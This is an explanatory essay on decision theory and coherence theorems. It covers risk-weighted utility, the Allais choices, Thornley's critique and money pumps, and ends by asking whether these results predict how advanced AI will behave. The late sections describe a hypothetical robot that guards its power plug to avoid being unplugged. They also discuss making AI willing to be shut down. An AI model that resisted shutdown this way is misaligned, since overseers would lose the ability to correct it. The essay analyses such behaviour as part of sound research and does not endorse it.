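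That description leads to strange predictions, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed. Suppose someone always turns down a coin toss that would lose them $100 or win them $110, however rich they are. If diminishing utility is the only reason, the value they place on an extra dollar must fall by at least 9% each time their wealth grows by $210. At that rate, even unlimited winnings have limited value to them. Rabin calculated that this person must also turn down a coin toss that would lose them $1,000 or win them any sum, no matter how large. Hardly anyone who turns down the small bet would refuse the large one no matter the prize.

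Buchak therefore adds a third ingredient to credences and utilities, a risk function r. If a gamble has two outcomes and p is the probability of the better one, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) is p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is p², a coin toss between nothing and $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally.

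With a suitable r, the rule fits the common choices in the Allais gambles. For example, r(p) could be 0.8p for probabilities up to 0.9 and then climb steeply to 1 at certainty. Chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45 would then have weights of 0.72, 0.40 and 0.36. The utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million could be 0, 1 and 1.2.

| Agent | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser | 1 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1B and 2B |
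| Risk-weighting agent | 1 | 0.864 | 0.40 | 0.432 | 1A and 2B |
| Worst-case agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1A, with no preference in the second pair |

All three agents have the same probabilities and utilities, so only their rules for combining the two can explain why they choose differently. The risk-weighting agent's credence in a win in 1B is 0.9, and its credence in a loss is 0.1. The weights 0.72, 0.40 and 0.36 are not its credences.

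Even with v chosen freely, the rule can't fit every set of choices. If r is p², the weights for 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45 are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.2025, and the common choices require v to be both below and above 100/81. Any other power of p fails for the same reason, because the weight for 0.45 is then the product of the weights for 0.5 and 0.9. To fit the common choices, r has to fall by a larger proportion from certainty to 90% than from 50% to 45%, although the probability falls by the same proportion in both cases.

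Buchak presents her rule as an account of what rationality permits, and critics dispute that. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several worries about rules of this kind, including that agents who follow them may turn down free information or make plans they later abandon. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg questioned how the rule handles the Allais choices, and James Joyce also wrote a commentary. Buchak answered them in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). These are serious questions about whether an ideal agent would use the rule. But showing that credences don't determine choices takes only a consistent rule that yields different choices from the same credences, and Buchak's rule does that.

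The worst-case agent follows an extreme case of Buchak's rule, in which r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, so it is indifferent between getting nothing and a coin toss that could win it £1. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) allows infinite weights. An agent with these weights can give the worst outcome priority over all others and still prefer a chance of a prize to no chance.

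### Could a finer description rescue expected utility?

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the outcomes are more than sums of money. Someone who loses with 1B gets nothing and also knows that they turned down a sure million. If that outcome has a utility of −1, then 1B is worth 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.98, slightly less than 1A. The utilities in the second pair don't change, because there was no sure million to turn down, so expected utility now fits both choices.

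This sensibly describes someone who would feel that regret, but as a general defence it has problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to the philosophers James Dreier and John Broome. If we can always split an outcome in two when the choices don't fit, expected utility theory may not rule out any choices. The theory also requires people to have preferences about impossible options, such as a guarantee of "nothing, after turning down a sure million" when no sure million was available.

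Yudkowsky discusses a similar excuse, that people value the feeling of certainty. He accepts that they might, but doubts that it is wise to give up a chance at $5 million for a minute of comfort. This dispute is about what people want and ought to want, so a theorem about plausibilities supports neither side.

### Machina and Schmeidler's theorem

Buchak's rule is only one way to use probabilities without averaging utilities. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) identified conditions under which an agent's choices reveal probabilities whether or not it maximises expected utility. Economists call such agents "probabilistically sophisticated".

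Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, describe these agents as choosing in two stages. The agent first uses its probabilities to turn each option into a lottery, a list of prizes and their probabilities. It then ranks the lotteries, and expected utility is only one way to do this. In the concert example, the first stage turns the park into a lottery with a 0.6 chance of 100, a 0.3 chance of 40 and a 0.1 chance of 0. Two agents with the same credences will produce the same lottery, but they may disagree about how good it is.

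According to *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), the only restriction on the second stage is that the ranking respect stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as good a chance of getting that prize or something better. For example, a lottery dominates the original if it raises the chance of $5 million from 45% to 50% and lowers the chance of nothing by the same amount. The survey also reports that choice data can distinguish these agents from expected-utility maximisers.

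Earlier derivations of probabilities from choices, such as Savage's, also produced expected utility, because they assumed some version of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect the preference between them. Allais's original gambles, which can be described as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, show how strong this assumption is.

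| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% gamble | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 10% gamble | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

The first two options differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and so do the last two. On those tickets, the sure million is the same as the 11% gamble, and the mixed gamble is the same as the 10% gamble. So under the principle, anyone who prefers the sure million to the mixed gamble must also prefer the 11% gamble to the 10% gamble. Most people prefer the sure million and the 10% gamble. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² allows both preferences. If $5 million has a utility of 2, the sure million is worth 1 and the mixed gamble 0.9901, while the 10% gamble is worth 0.02 and the 11% gamble 0.0121.

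Machina and Schmeidler replace the sure-thing principle with a weaker condition, which applies only when two options swap a better and a worse prize between two events. If an agent would rather have $100 on A and nothing on B than the other way round, it must also prefer a car on A and a bicycle on B to the reverse, whatever happens if neither event occurs. This lets us read the preference as a judgement that A is at least as probable as B. The Allais choices don't violate the condition, because neither pair of options involves such a swap. On the eleven tickets where the options in each pair differ, one option gives the same prize on every ticket, and the other gives a larger prize on ten and nothing on the eleventh.

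Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but they would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two choices differ only in whether yellow also pays $100. If these people always preferred to have the prize on the more probable event, red would have to be both more and less probable than black. So we can't attribute a single set of probabilities to them in this way, as we can to people who make the Allais choices. Both groups depart from expected utility, but only Ellsberg's example gives us a reason to doubt that people have probabilities at all.

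### Can choices reveal the beliefs of less orderly agents?

Some agents with probabilities don't even respect stochastic dominance. In a well-known example of Machina's, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Judged only by who gets the treat, the coin toss is no better than its two equally good results, so her preference conflicts with dominance, even though she can be clear that heads has a probability of 1/2. Grant's *Subjective Probability Without Monotonicity* (1995) characterises probabilistically sophisticated agents without requiring them to respect dominance.

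Real people also choose dominated lotteries by mistake. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, cites an experiment with these two options:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

The first option gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, but most subjects chose the second. Neth thinks they probably used an imperfect shortcut. It would be odd to conclude from their choice that they had no idea how probable the prizes were.

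Neth's own theorem recovers probabilities from a narrow set of choices. In each one, the agent chooses which of two events a good prize should depend on, and the good and bad prizes are the same in every bet. An agent can meet the theorem's conditions even if it makes the Allais choices, picks dominated lotteries in other choices, can't compare life as a doctor with life as a rock star, or recognises only two outcomes, good and bad. But it must be able to compare the events themselves, so the agent from an earlier example that couldn't rank rain against a spin of a wheel would not meet the conditions.

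Neth also points out that if only expected-utility maximisers had probabilities, the advice to maximise expected utility would be useless, because maximisers already follow it and no one else would have the probabilities needed to follow it. Anyone who thinks that people who choose 1A and 2B ought to change their minds must therefore suppose that those people already have credences.

The worst-case agent is harder for this approach. It is indifferent between a prize if a coin lands heads and the same prize if a particular lottery ticket wins, because the worst outcome of either bet is winning nothing. From its choices, we would have to conclude that it thinks the two events equally probable. Some decision theorists hold that credences are only a way of describing preferences, and they could deny that this agent has the credences in the concert forecast. But they couldn't say the same of the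 risk-weighting agent with r(p) = 0.8p up to 0.9, because it always prefers to have a prize depend on the more probable event. So even if we define credences by choices, an agent can have probabilities without maximising expected utility. Cox's theorem applies to whatever numbers a reasoner assigns to propositions, whether or not they are defined by its choices, so it covers even a program that only prints forecasts.

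### How Jaynes got from beliefs to decisions

Jaynes opened his treatment of decision theory by distinguishing inference from decision, and went on to discuss Daniel Bernoulli's proposal to value money by its usefulness and Abraham Wald's theory of decisions. *An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm* (2007) sets out the procedure he arrived at:

1. List the possible states of the world.
2. Give them the prior probabilities that maximise entropy, subject to what you know.
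3. Update on any further evidence by Bayes's theorem.
4. List the possible decisions.
5. Specify a loss function, which says how bad each decision would be in each state.
6. Make the decision with the lowest expected loss.

Cox's theorem applies to the probabilities in steps 2 and 3. The loss function is a separate input that expresses what the user wants to accomplish, and it can change the decision even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a shop thinks that tomorrow's post will bring no parcels with probability 0.4, one with probability 0.3 and five with probability 0.3, and it must give a single number as its estimate. If the loss is the square of the error, the best estimate is the average, 1.8. If the loss is the size of the error, the best estimate is 1. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the best estimate is 0.

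Jaynes thought loss functions were far more arbitrary than priors. He had principles, such as maximum entropy, for turning information into a prior, but no comparable principle for working out what someone should want. He found it strange that critics who objected to arbitrary priors accepted arbitrary loss functions so easily.

Step 6 is a further addition. The shop could follow the first five steps and then choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case loss. If loss is the squared or absolute error, that estimate would be 2.5, halfway between zero and five. This would combine the same theory of inference with a different theory of decision, and no rule about "and" or "not" excludes it.

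Wald's complete class theorem brings in losses, and it favours decision rules that match those of a Bayesian with some prior, but that prior needn't be the agent's own. The agent that books the hall to avoid the worst case chooses like an expected-utility maximiser who gives a storm a probability of 0.9, although its own credence is 0.1. To get Jaynes's final step, one has to require the agent to choose by averaging losses, weighted by its own credences.

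## Do other coherence theorems supply the missing step?

Writers who use Cox's theorem in arguments about choice usually cite it alongside results about bets, preferences and losses. The best case for doing so is that if Cox's theorem covers belief and another theorem covers choice, the two together might establish what neither establishes alone.

### The argument from agreement

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky compares the theorems to spotlights shining on one structure. He argues from a large family of theorems supporting expected utility, rather than from any single result, and says he doesn't know even 5% of the variants. He claims that expected utility's academic competitors have nothing comparable.

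The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came to a similar view in *On expected utility* (2022), after working through several of the proofs. He thinks the strongest arguments for maximising expected utility come from "a cluster of related theorems", which he finds pretty compelling as a group, although he did not fully see why Cox's theorem works. He rejects the popular argument that maximising expected utility gives better results in the long run. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The gamble saves ten lives on average, but if you face the choice only once, you will probably save nobody.

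Some alignment researchers draw a more modest conclusion. They grant that every known theorem has gaps, but think the agreement among them points to a better theorem that nobody has found yet. One gap is that an idealised market wastes no resources, yet economists have shown that it needn't behave like any single expected-utility maximiser. The better theorem might therefore show that an efficient system behaves like a market of expected-utility maximisers.

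Agreement of this kind can be good evidence. In the 1930s, logicians defined "computable" in several very different ways and proved that the definitions all picked out the same functions, which persuaded most people that they had found the right idea. A similar argument for expected utility would need theorems that all pick out the same agents.

### What each theorem assumes and concludes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries whose probabilities are already known. An agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

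- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or counts them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a given chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

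The agents who shared a weather forecast for the concert all satisfied Cox's requirements, but some of them violate these axioms. The agent with no fixed way to weigh the audience against the neighbours violates completeness. The agent that guards against the worst case violates continuity, because it prefers a guaranteed mediocre result to any gamble with a chance of a terrible one, however small the chance.

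Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Readers often take it to be a result about dominated choices, perhaps because of how Savage motivated it. Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage introduced the sure-thing principle only as an informal dominance condition, to motivate two of his postulates, and hardly discussed it afterwards.

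| Theorem | Starting point | Conclusion | Penalty for violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | Real-valued plausibilities that meet his requirements | The plausibilities can be rescaled into probabilities | None |
| Dutch book | Credences that serve as prices for bets | The credences obey the probability axioms, or some set of bets guarantees a loss | A certain loss |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities, and preferences that satisfy the four axioms | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility | None |
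| Savage | Preferences that satisfy his axioms, including completeness | The agent has probabilities and utilities, and ranks options by expected utility | None |
| Wald (complete class) | A utility for every outcome, and the ability to randomise | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A policy that another policy beats somewhere and never does worse than |

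Only Wald's theorem has both expected utility in its conclusion and a penalty for violating it, so it matters most here.

### Wald's theorem on a strange farm

Carlsmith illustrates Wald's theorem with a farmer who cares only about apples and doesn't know whether the farm is normal or weird. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a weird farm, planting apples yields only carrots, and planting carrots yields five apples.

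Each policy corresponds to a pair of numbers, the apples it yields on the normal farm and on the weird one. Planting apples gives (10, 0), planting carrots gives (0, 5) and doing nothing gives (0, 0). The farmer can reach any point in the triangle between these by randomising. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose the crop gives an average of (5, 2.5). Doing nothing is dominated, because other policies yield more on one farm and no less on the other. The undominated policies are those on the edge from (10, 0) to (0, 5), where more apples on one farm always mean fewer on the other.

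That edge is the line x + 2y = 10. Dividing by 3 gives

(1/3)x + (2/3)y = 10/3.

So for someone who assigns probability 1/3 to the normal farm and 2/3 to the weird farm, every policy on the edge has an expected yield of 10/3 apples, and no policy has a higher expected yield. The general proof works the same way. If a policy is undominated, a line (or a plane, when there are more possibilities) separates what the agent can achieve from what would be better, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities.

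As with the agent that booked the hall, these probabilities needn't be the farmer's own. A farmer who is 99% sure that the farm is normal expects 0.05 apples from planting carrots instead of 9.9, but planting carrots is still undominated because no other choice does as well on the weird farm. If the list of possible worlds is long enough, Wald's condition excludes hardly anything. Carlsmith imagines a world in which the gods richly reward anyone who sticks a pencil in their eye. As long as that world is on the list, sticking a pencil in your eye is undominated.

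The theorem also assumes some of what people use it to prove. It starts with a real-valued utility for each outcome, so the agent's preferences between outcomes are already complete. And it values a randomised policy in each world by its average utility, so it already uses expected utility for the agent's own coin tosses.

A contributor to a LessWrong discussion in June 2024 showed why randomising matters. Suppose you can bet $1 on heads, bet $1 on tails or pass, and each bet gains $2 if it wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. Neither bet dominates passing, because each loses money on one side of the coin. But whatever probability you give heads, at least one bet has an expected gain of 50 cents or more, so passing is never the best option in expectation. If you choose between the bets by tossing a second, fair coin, your average gain is 50 cents whichever way the first coin lands. Passing is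 dominated only if you can randomise like this and you count that average gain as better than nothing.

The same discussion produced a version of the theorem for agents that nearly satisfy its condition. If no available policy beats the agent's by more than some amount in every world, then for some probabilities the agent's expected utility is within that amount of the best possible. A farmer who gets (4, 2) could increase the yield on both farms at once by at most 2/3 of an apple each. With probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the farmer's expected yield is 8/3, which is 2/3 below the maximum. This partly answers the complaint that coherence is too strict an ideal to apply to real agents, but the approximate version also takes utilities as given.

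### Can the theorems support one another?

Someone could try to combine Cox's theorem with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, using the probabilities from the first as inputs to the second. The combined argument is valid if we add the premise that the agent judges each option only by its prizes and how probable it thinks they are. But anyone who doubts independence or completeness can accept everything Cox proved and still reject the conclusion, because those are two of the four axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern use to constrain choice.

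The spotlight argument is meant to work differently, like several witnesses who tell the same story. Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) discusses formal results that philosophers have taken to show that agreement between reports supports a claim only if each report supports it alone. Suppose that three independent witnesses give the same report. If each was twice as likely to give it if it were true than if it were false, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by eight, but if each was equally likely to give it either way, the odds don't change. The formal results hold only under certain conditions, and Poston is concerned with their limits, but the worry applies to Cox's theorem. Both expected-utility maximisers and agents that guard against the worst case can meet Cox's requirements, so the theorem is no evidence about which kind an ideal agent would be.

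The theorems about choice don't provide independent support, because those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Wald all assume complete preferences. If an ideal agent may have incomplete preferences, none of the three applies to it, and neither would any other theorem that assumes completeness.

Multiplying utilities by probabilities emerges from axioms about lotteries, from axioms about preferences that don't assume probabilities, and from the geometry of undominated policies. This agreement still suggests that expected utility is more than an arbitrary convention for agents whose preferences are already complete. But the theorems don't pick out the same class of agents, unlike the definitions of "computable", which picked out the same functions.

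### Thornley's objection

Besides saying that the theorems point to the same conclusion, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that not being viewable as an expected-utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied in 2023 that any theorem shows this. His essay *There are no coherence theorems* compared each result that alignment writers had cited with the claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

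None of the coherence theorems supplies the missing step. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's refers to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve a guaranteed loss, but they constrain only credences. Cox's theorem involves neither losses nor preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an agent whose preferences form no cycles must have a consistent ranking. But an agent can avoid cycles without ranking all its options, like the agent that couldn't rank the park and the hall. For example, an agent may have no preference between its long-lost wedding album and a Fabergé egg, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg, yet still prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. No set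 of utilities fits these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both versions of the egg.

One alignment researcher replied that the dispute is partly about how to put theorems into English. A summary of a theorem never lists every assumption, since many are hidden in the definitions. For example, suppose an agent names a price for switching from any possible world to any other. If no round trip costs it money overall, its preferences can't run in a circle. This is a genuine theorem about avoiding exploitation, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. On this view, Thornley read informal summaries too literally.

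Thornley and this critic agreed about what the theorems prove but disagreed about whether it was harmless to leave out the assumptions of completeness and transitivity. The omission matters because these assumptions are part of the conclusion, whereas it is usually harmless to omit an assumption that readers would grant anyway. An expected-utility maximiser has complete preferences by definition, so a theorem that assumes completeness can't be a reason to expect it. Another reader objected that anyone who rejects these arguments needs a better case against completeness. That seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since Thornley was denying that others had proved something.

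In June 2024, a LessWrong user who had searched hard for a refutation of the essay asked whether one existed. One respondent conceded that none of the classic theorems shows that a powerful agent must be an expected-utility maximiser, and said that such a theorem would first need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent. That August, Wentworth (2024) offered a result for a much simpler setting in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. In this setting, the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. Because the setting involves no chance, a theorem of this kind can't show that an agent must weight outcomes by their probabilities.

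### The egg and the album

A money pump might still supply the argument for completeness that the theorems lack. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and can trade A for B, then B for A-minus. It may make both trades, because it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus. It would then have the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

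The agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would then keep B rather than trade it for A-minus. The agent doesn't prefer A-minus to B, so keeping B doesn't go against its preferences.

He also argues that the policy never requires such an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between two options, one of which is worse than A. The policy tells it to take the other. This would go against its preferences only if the other option were the worse of the two. But then, if its preferences are transitive, both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would never have turned A down. The argument therefore assumes the agent knows what trades are coming. Thornley later became less confident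 that this is a reasonable assumption about advanced AI.

The policy has more trouble when chance is involved. Suppose a fair coin will decide what the agent gets. If it lands heads, the agent will get the album and can exchange it for the egg plus a dollar. If it lands tails, the agent will get the egg and can exchange it for the album plus a dollar. In either case the agent has no preference between keeping what it has and exchanging it, so it may plan to refuse both exchanges. That plan would give it an even chance of the egg or the album. Planning to accept both exchanges would give it the same even chance, plus a dollar for certain.

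Thornley's policy, applied to one trade at a time, doesn't prevent this loss, because the agent never ends up with something it likes less than what it turned down. To avoid it, the agent has to compare whole plans. That rules out refusing both exchanges, but the agent can still accept both, always end up with the egg, or always end up with the album. An expected-utility maximiser could choose any of these three plans, depending on how much it valued the egg and the album. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses the principle behind this comparison, that one should prefer a gamble whose chances are better in the relevant sense.

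This pattern is fairly general. According to Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences*, an agent that satisfies a standard set of axioms without completeness has a convex set of expected utilities instead of just one. The agent prefers one option to another only when the first has higher expected utility under every member of the set. If the agent can also randomise between plans, the geometry behind Wald's theorem applies again, so a plan is best under at least one member of the set whenever no other plan beats it under all of them.

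Alignment researchers have argued about whether an agent with incomplete preferences must pursue a dominated strategy. John Wentworth wrote in 2019 that an agent could refuse to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom, without pursuing one. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reversed that view and argued that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, responded with theorems about how such agents can avoid one. The question matters to Thornley because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to make an AI willing to be shut down.

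A commenter on Petersen's essay objected that under this proposal the agent still loses its incompleteness, only at the start. An agent that avoids dominated plans by choosing one plan for its whole future may behave from then on as if it had complete preferences. This seems right for an agent that can plan for everything, and it is the best reply to Thornley. But the agent's preferences still don't determine which utility function it will appear to have, and an agent that meets unforeseen choices one at a time can favour the egg today and the album next year.

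### Two cents for changing one's mind

People who make the Allais choices take the sure million from one pair of gambles and the 45% chance of five million from the other. Their preferences may be complete, but they violate independence. Yudkowsky describes how such people could lose two cents as a result.

A switch is set to the sure million. Someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if tails, the player gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of one million, and pays a penny to turn the switch and get a 45% chance of five million instead. The coin lands tails. The player now has a 90% chance of five million, prefers the sure million, and pays another penny to turn the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved two cents, or one cent if the coin had landed heads.

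This works only on a player who doesn't expect to change their mind. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what they will want later and plans around it, so they don't pay the first penny. They can still lose money in other ways. If the switch started at the five-million gamble, they would pay a penny to have it glued there, because they know they would otherwise turn it after the toss. If they could trust themselves to leave it alone, they would get the same gamble for free.

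In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen described a "resolute" chooser, who makes the best plan at the outset and sticks to it. This player pays the first penny, leaves the switch alone after the toss, and gets the gamble they wanted at the start, so they don't pay to end up back where they started. But when the coin lands tails, they turn down a sure million that they would prefer if they considered only what is still possible.

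The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from two assumptions: that people carry out their plans, and that each choice depends only on what is still possible. Yudkowsky's player fails to carry out a plan, and the resolute chooser lets a closed-off possibility affect a later choice. Losing two cents therefore counts against combining the Allais preferences with a habit of ignoring the past, not against the preferences alone. But resolute choice sometimes makes an agent take something it likes less, which Thornley's policy never does, so the money pump for independence is harder to dismiss than the one for completeness. However, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money pumps for all four axioms, assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three, including independence.

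A LessWrong essay from March 2026 argued for giving up independence, comparing it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before finding consistent geometries without it. The essay is right that Hammond's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. Its examples are less convincing. One is an investor who maximises the long-run growth of their wealth, and so refuses to keep staking everything on a bet that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth rises by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together leave the investor with only 90% of what they had, so repeating the bet would almost certainly ruin them. As a commenter pointed out, this investor is maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm is an ordinary utility function, so the investor's preferences satisfy independence.

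The essay also argues that people can reasonably take more risk when choosing between X and Y if Z is a large safety net. But in the axiom, they get Z instead of X or Y. If they reach the risky choice, they have already missed out on Z, so it can't protect them from a bad result.

### Expected utility and sure improvements

Recent work on Savage's theorem questions whether an agent who maximizes expected utility must respect dominance. Savage's axioms allow an agent to count two options as equal even when one is better whatever happens.

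Savage's axioms allow a draw that picks a positive whole number, with each number having a probability of zero. Ordinary probability theory forbids this, because infinitely many zeros would have to add up to 1, but the axioms imply only that probabilities add up correctly for finitely many events. One ticket pays $1 whatever the number. Another pays $1 plus a bonus of 1/n dollars if the number is n, so it always pays more. The numbers up to a million have a total probability of zero, and above a million the bonus is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, so the expected bonus is no more than that. The same argument works for any other cut-off, so the expected bonus is smaller than every positive amount and must be zero. If utility is proportional to money, the two tickets therefore have equal expected utility.

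Shuo Li's *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) reports that ties of this kind usually arise under Savage's axioms, and *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) develops the result formally. Thornley had objected that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't require expected utility. Li told him that the result goes further, because it shows that satisfying Savage's axioms doesn't prevent dominated choices.

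Decision theorists already knew of such cases. The problem disappears when every option has finitely many possible outcomes, so it gives little reason to think that maximising expected utility would harm a real agent. An agent that wanted to avoid dominated options in the infinite case could keep Savage's axioms for most purposes but would need another rule to break ties in favour of the ticket that always pays more.

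## Do these theorems predict how advanced AI will behave?

A theorem about rational choice describes agents that meet its conditions, so predicting an AI system's behavior from one also requires a reason to think the system will meet them. Alignment writers usually start from the premise that a sufficiently advanced AI won't pursue dominated strategies. Thornley denied that any theorem shows that agents who avoid such strategies must maximize expected utility. The premise still matters because it is the part of the argument about real machines.

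### Why would an AI avoid dominated strategies?

Yudkowsky and Arbital claim only that people won't spot an advanced AI working against its own goals, much as spectators can't tell which of a superhuman chess program's moves are mistakes. A stronger claim is that the AI won't pursue dominated strategies at all.

Training is one reason to expect either. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever has earned high scores. If the scores depend on results, a system that trades pizza slices in a circle and ends up a penny poorer will score slightly worse than one that doesn't, so training should make such trades rarer. Natural selection would have worked on animals in much the same way.

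This pressure is weak when the losses are small. Suppose a system is trained only on its total earnings from each task, which average $100 and typically vary by $10 either way through luck. Over n tasks, the random error in the average is about $10/√n, so it takes a million tasks to shrink it to a penny. Halpern's locker reasoner would lose less than a ten-thousandth of a penny on tickets worth a trillion pounds, and no realistic amount of training on profits would correct it. Training might therefore make a system's beliefs nearly probabilistic, at least in the kinds of situation it was trained on, but we shouldn't expect them to satisfy the axioms exactly.

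Competition could also remove wasteful behaviour. In a school's pretend stock market, for example, some pupils might trade only to make the price display show 666. They would lose money to the other pupils and soon run out, so the pupils who trade for profit would end up setting the prices. This works only because traders need money to keep trading, so an AI system whose owner pays for its electricity regardless of what it earns is under less pressure to avoid waste.

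An AI might also correct its own inconsistencies. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks that the pressure to be coherent pushes a system towards consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, which she calls being goal-directed. But that pressure doesn't determine which outcomes the system will favour. Yudkowsky's pizza trader can break the circle by reversing any one of their three preferences, and each reversal makes a different pizza the favourite. They could also keep all three preferences and stop accepting trades.

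### Shah's twitching robot

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that an AI could satisfy all the axioms of expected utility without pursuing anything we would recognise as a goal. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, his reasoning is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

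The first premise is true if utilities can apply to whole histories of the world. A robot whose motors follow a fixed list of random numbers only twitches, but it maximises expected utility if every history in which it follows the list has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that, whatever we see an agent do, it could have a utility function that ranks the history we saw above all others.

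Whether an expected-utility maximiser would resist being unplugged depends on its utility function. Suppose the robot instead earned one point for each twitch on a list of ten, and its owner was about to unplug it after three. A point-maximiser would give up one twitch to guard the plug and earn nine points, but the real robot wouldn't. To describe the real robot, the utility function must give no points for any twitch after the first departure from the list. Both machines can be expected-utility maximisers, but only the one that tries to bring about as many twitches as possible has a reason to protect its power supply.

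Shah's argument also applies to the premise about dominated strategies, because whether a strategy is dominated depends on what the agent cares about. If the pizza trader most prefers the history in which they pay a penny to trade in a circle, they got what they wanted. So the forecast that an AI will avoid dominated strategies doesn't rule out any behaviour until someone specifies what the AI cares about.

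The *Comment* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Another alignment researcher's reply suggests what the connection might be. The theorems gain content once we specify a scarce resource that the system values only as a means to other things. We can then infer the system's other preferences from how it uses that resource.

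For example, energy is a resource for a bacterium looking for food. If the bacterium will spend up to 3 units of energy to reach one patch of sugar but only 1 unit to reach another, it values the first patch more. If it spends 8 units to reach a patch it could have reached for 5, with no other benefit in any circumstances, it has wasted energy, and no utility function that treats energy purely as a resource fits its behaviour. The claim that such a utility function fits the behaviour of bacteria is therefore testable and could turn out to be false.

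The reply shows that expected utility is not always an empty description. But it adds two assumptions, that the system wants more of the resource and that it doesn't care how the resource is used. Shah's construction violates the second. Both assumptions are easy to defend for a bacterium, but for an AI that nobody has built yet, they are close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

The argument for goal-directed AI therefore has two parts. The first is that the AI will care mainly about future outcomes. The second is that an agent which cares about outcomes and pursues them well will act roughly like an expected-utility maximiser. Coherence arguments are about the second part. The usual support for the first is that developers already train systems on long tasks and score them by results, and will probably continue to do so. That seems a good reason, but it is a prediction about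 what companies will do, and it could be wrong if developers also train their systems to care about how they get results.

### A Bayesian predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian but no goals. One component would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to understand the world without acting on it. Its designers want it to help human scientists, assist research on safer AI, and act as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

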